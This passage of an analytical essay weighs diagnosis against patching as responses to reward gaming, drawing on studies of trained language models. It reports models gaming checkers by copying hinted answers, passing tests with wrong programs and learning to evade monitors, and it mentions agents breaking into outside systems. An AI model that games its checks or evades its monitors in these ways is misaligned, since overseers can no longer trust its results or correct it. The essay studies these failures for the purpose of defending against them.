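The formulas did 11.7 per cent better than direct control by the language model, which did no better than leaving the starting settings alone. Zhong and colleagues conclude that explicit rules can outperform a system whose reasoning nobody can inspect, because limits on the size of each change prevent instability and formulas respond consistently to the same inputs.

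A simpler explanation is that the method may have won only because it ended up providing the most visits. In every test run, the formulas raised the chance of a visit from 0.3 to its maximum of 0.5, lowered the qualifying threshold from 0.6 to its minimum of 0.4, and left the social events unchanged. If 10 residents were above 0.6 and 20 were above 0.4, the starting settings would produce 3 visits at a time on average, and the final settings would produce 10. Zhong and colleagues didn't try a fixed policy at the final settings, which would have required no diagnosis and might have done just as well.

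The paper's sensitivity tests also fail to support the first reason. Setting the limit on each update to 0.03 or 0.08 instead of 0.05 did not change the result. Raising the priority threshold from 0.75 to 0.85 increased loneliness to 0.680, about the level of the fixed policy, so the gain depended on whether the language model's scores exceeded the threshold. The main results come from only four test seeds. Two of them average 0.636 in the sensitivity tests, which is inconsistent with the reported four-seed average of 0.607 and standard deviation of 0.020.

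The residents don't game anything either. A real resident who wanted a visit might try to appear lonelier than they are, but these residents have no reason to. The experiment supports keeping a record of why a policy changed, but it offers no evidence on whether diagnosis corrects gaming.

### Evidence from trained AI agents

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) prove in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* that developers cannot, in general, diagnose gaming from training records alone. They study training in which an automatic checker gives each answer a reward of 1 or 0, and assume that the checker accepts every correct answer but also some wrong ones. The record contains the questions, the answers and the checker's verdicts. It would look the same whether all the accepted answers were correct or half of them were wrong, because correctness affects nothing in it.

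Tests such as counting arrivals on each side of eight minutes can still be useful despite the theorem, because they add knowledge from outside the record, in this case that honest arrival times should vary smoothly. The theorem shows that some such knowledge is necessary and that more verdicts from the same checker can't replace it.

Moya and colleagues then used audits to add outside knowledge. They trained a small language model, Qwen2-0.5B, to replace each digit in a sequence according to given rules. The checker that determined the reward tested only the last two digits. Every prompt contained a hint with the last two digits right and the earlier ones wrong, so the model could earn the reward by copying the hint. After ordinary training, the checker accepted 99.4 per cent of the model's answers to test questions, but only 2.2 per cent of the answers were correct.

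In other runs, audits checked whether accepted answers were entirely correct, and training used the results to make accepted errors less likely. Auditing every accepted answer raised the share of correct answers to 97.2 per cent. Auditing a random quarter of them achieved 95.2 per cent, which suggests that a check can work well even if the developer can't run it on every answer. The model had seen examples of copying before this training began, so the experiment doesn't show whether audits would stop a trick that nobody had anticipated. It also didn't compare audits with a patch, such as the obvious one of making the checker look at every digit.

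*Countdown-Code* (2026) compares four corrections on a trained model, including penalties for detected gaming and the removal of bad examples before training. A third, inoculation prompting, tells the model to exploit the loophole during training and drops that instruction when the model is in use. All four brought the rate of gaming below 20 per cent, but only penalties and the removal of bad examples preserved legitimate performance. All four need some information about which answers are truly correct or which game the score, and none closes the loophole.

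*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) comes closest to a direct comparison. The researchers trained a small language model, Qwen3-4B, on three tasks with known loopholes. In some runs they removed the loophole, which amounts to a perfect patch. In others they kept it and added a monitor. The monitor was either a language model that judged the answers or a probe, a small classifier that reads the trained model's internal activity. They ran each version with ten random seeds.

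On the coding task, removing the loophole worked clearly better than using a basic monitor. Most runs with a basic monitor still ended in gaming, and their honest performance was lower than the model achieved without the loophole. After the researchers improved the monitors, the results on a medical task were much closer. Gaming fell to about the level seen with the loophole removed. The probe lowered performance by 1.2 percentage points, while the language-model monitor did not lower it. On a biography-writing task, the improved language-model monitor stopped the gaming, but the improved probe reduced it by only 9 points.

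The results on the medical task are encouraging for diagnosis because the instructions to the language-model monitor didn't mention the loophole. But the researchers also gave the model easier questions, so the improvement isn't due to the monitor alone. The patch had an even greater advantage, since the researchers knew the loophole and removed it before training began. In practice, developers patch a loophole after it has caused a problem, and the agent may already have another exploit.

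No published experiment appears to compare the two methods on trained AI agents under equal conditions. A researcher could do so by combining existing designs and training two sets of copies of a model on rules like SocioHack's. One rule-maker would patch every exploit for the first set, while another would correct the second set's rewards whenever a stated diagnostic crossed its threshold. Both rule-makers would get the same amount of computing and the same number of rounds. A scorer that neither had seen would then measure the damage to each regulation's aim and count the legitimate plans that no longer passed.

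### Diagnostics that become targets

Agents may learn to pass a test for gaming, as they learn to satisfy any other measure with consequences attached. Wong and colleagues observed this repeatedly. Monitors that were highly accurate before training became much less accurate during it, as the model found kinds of answer that the monitors misjudged. Some of what it learned also worked on monitors it had not trained against. After training against one judge had reduced that judge's accuracy by 43 per cent, three other judges were also 30 to 34 per cent less accurate. Replacing a monitor with a similar one may therefore be a weak defence.

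They also simulated monitors that had the correct answer but gave the wrong verdict at random. Versions with 70 or 90 per cent accuracy matched or outperformed real monitors that had been at least as accurate before training. Agents can't predict random mistakes, so they can't learn to exploit them. The researchers estimated that gaming earned an average reward of 0.8 under the 90 per cent version, compared with about 1.25 for an honest attempt. A real monitor makes the same kind of mistake each time, so an agent that learns to predict those mistakes can escape the penalty, which makes gaming worthwhile again.

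This is an argument for random audits by someone who can establish the truth, and against attaching a large penalty to a diagnostic. In Wong and colleagues' experiments, heavy or frequent penalties suppressed more gaming but gave the model a stronger incentive to evade the monitor, while light and infrequent ones had little effect. A ministry could instead use the diagnostic only to decide whether to redesign the payment, without fining any service over its ratio. A service would then gain less by manipulating its own figures, though services that profit from the current payment would still share an interest in keeping the ratio low.

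Patches have the same weakness, since SocioHack's model learned to comply with their wording.

### Late evidence and quick patches

Another objection is that harm often comes to light late. A drug's side effects may take years to appear, and a dispatch rule may cause deaths long before they show up in the survival figures. The outcome check in He's simulation still worked when the harm signal was partly delayed, but the simulation doesn't show how long the delay could be before the check failed. The delay does discourage patient agents from distorting their results, but that helps little if the harm is irreversible. A ministry that suspects crews are arriving without defibrillators should forbid the practice the same day.

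Patching is usually faster than diagnosis, but it can allow more gaming in the long run. Suppose, in a hypothetical case, that a service needs eight weeks to find a new trick after each patch, and the ministry needs four weeks to notice the trick and forbid it. The service then games the rule a third of the time, or about 17 weeks a year. A diagnosis takes 26 weeks, and the service games the rule throughout, but the redesigned payment then removes the incentive permanently. Patching allows less gaming in total for the first 78 weeks. After two years, it has allowed about 35 weeks of gaming, compared with 26 under diagnosis.

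If the ministry patches while it diagnoses, the service has only about 9 weeks of gaming in total. But each patch changes the data. Once the ministry forbids late clock starts, the cluster of arrivals just before eight minutes may disappear, and the diagnostic team may conclude that nothing is wrong with the payment. The ministry should therefore keep the earlier records and analyse the periods before and after each patch separately.

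The speed of patching is also easy to overrate, because a quick patch may be faulty. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) examines programming tasks in which a program earns the reward by passing a set of tests. If the tests accept a wrong program, the natural patch is to add another test. When a language model wrote these extra tests, 61.9 per cent of them rejected the task's own reference solution. A second language model judged that the new tests had repaired seven tasks, but only one of the repairs was real. The remedy is to run each new test on both the reference solution and the wrong program before adopting it. With such checks, Rajan obtained working tests for 290 of 324 wrong programs in one set of training data.

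Careful repair takes longer. Rajan reports that the maintainers of the SWE-bench Pro benchmark spent 404 hours of engineers' time repairing or retiring 480 of its 731 tasks, about 50 minutes each. After this work, a language model given one attempt at each of 100 sampled tasks still found a way to pass 23 of them with a wrong program.

Rajan cites an experiment, with its analysis planned in advance, on whether leaky tests harm training on simple programming problems. It found a difference of 0.20 points on held-out problems. A developer with a thousand known leaks may therefore do better to find out which ones affect what the agent learns than to patch them all in the order they were found. The developers of Avalon-M1 did something similar when they used audits to decide what to patch, so in a training environment diagnosis can be the first stage of patching.

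### Narrower tasks and simpler metrics

Diagnosis and patching both accept that agents will have broad abilities and imperfect rewards, and try to correct the results. *Narrow Metrics Teach AI Agents to Cheat, Hack, and Flatter* (2026), by the economist Daron Acemoglu, proposes changing the tasks and rewards instead. Acemoglu was responding to incidents in which AI agents had broken into outside computer systems, including an attack by OpenAI's agents on the AI company Hugging Face. He suspects that "distorted intelligence" is to blame. In his account, developers keep retraining the same large model to score well on one measure after another, and each round may distort its behaviour elsewhere. He says the models are too opaque for anyone to be sure.

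The article, also published in The Korea Times as *Distorted intelligence at the AI frontier* (2026), recommends simpler metrics, which should be harder to game. It also recommends applications that each handle a narrow field, with a metric carefully fitted to that field. A model trained and used only for legal work could still game its metric, but this shouldn't cause problems outside legal work.

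The two halves of the proposal depend on each other. In the multi-task model, a simple measure of a broad job draws effort away from everything it omits. A narrow job has fewer qualities to omit, so a simple measure can cover more of it. But narrow tasks can still be gamed. Moya and colleagues' model only had to replace digits, and it learned to copy a wrong answer almost every time. The eight-minute target was also a simple measure of one part of an ambulance service's work, and staff falsified the times. A narrow task can still limit the damage, because a program without access to outside computers can't break into them.

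Joshua Gans (2026), in *The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI*, objects that such "walls on use" would discourage experiments and leave them to a few. He argues that many current uses of AI would never have emerged if governments or the industry had confined it to approved fields. Gans would rather deal with AI's distortions after they appear, as societies do with people's. That approach works only if somebody notices the distortion and can repair the harm, so it suits a chatbot that flatters its users better than an agent that can attack a hospital's computers.

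A developer could test Acemoglu's explanation by training one copy of a model only on legal work and another on legal work, coding and mathematics, with the same legal metric for both. If the second copy games the legal metric more, or behaves worse on tasks that neither copy trained on, repeated retraining is probably part of the cause. If both game it equally, the metric is more likely at fault, and narrowing the model's field would not fix it.
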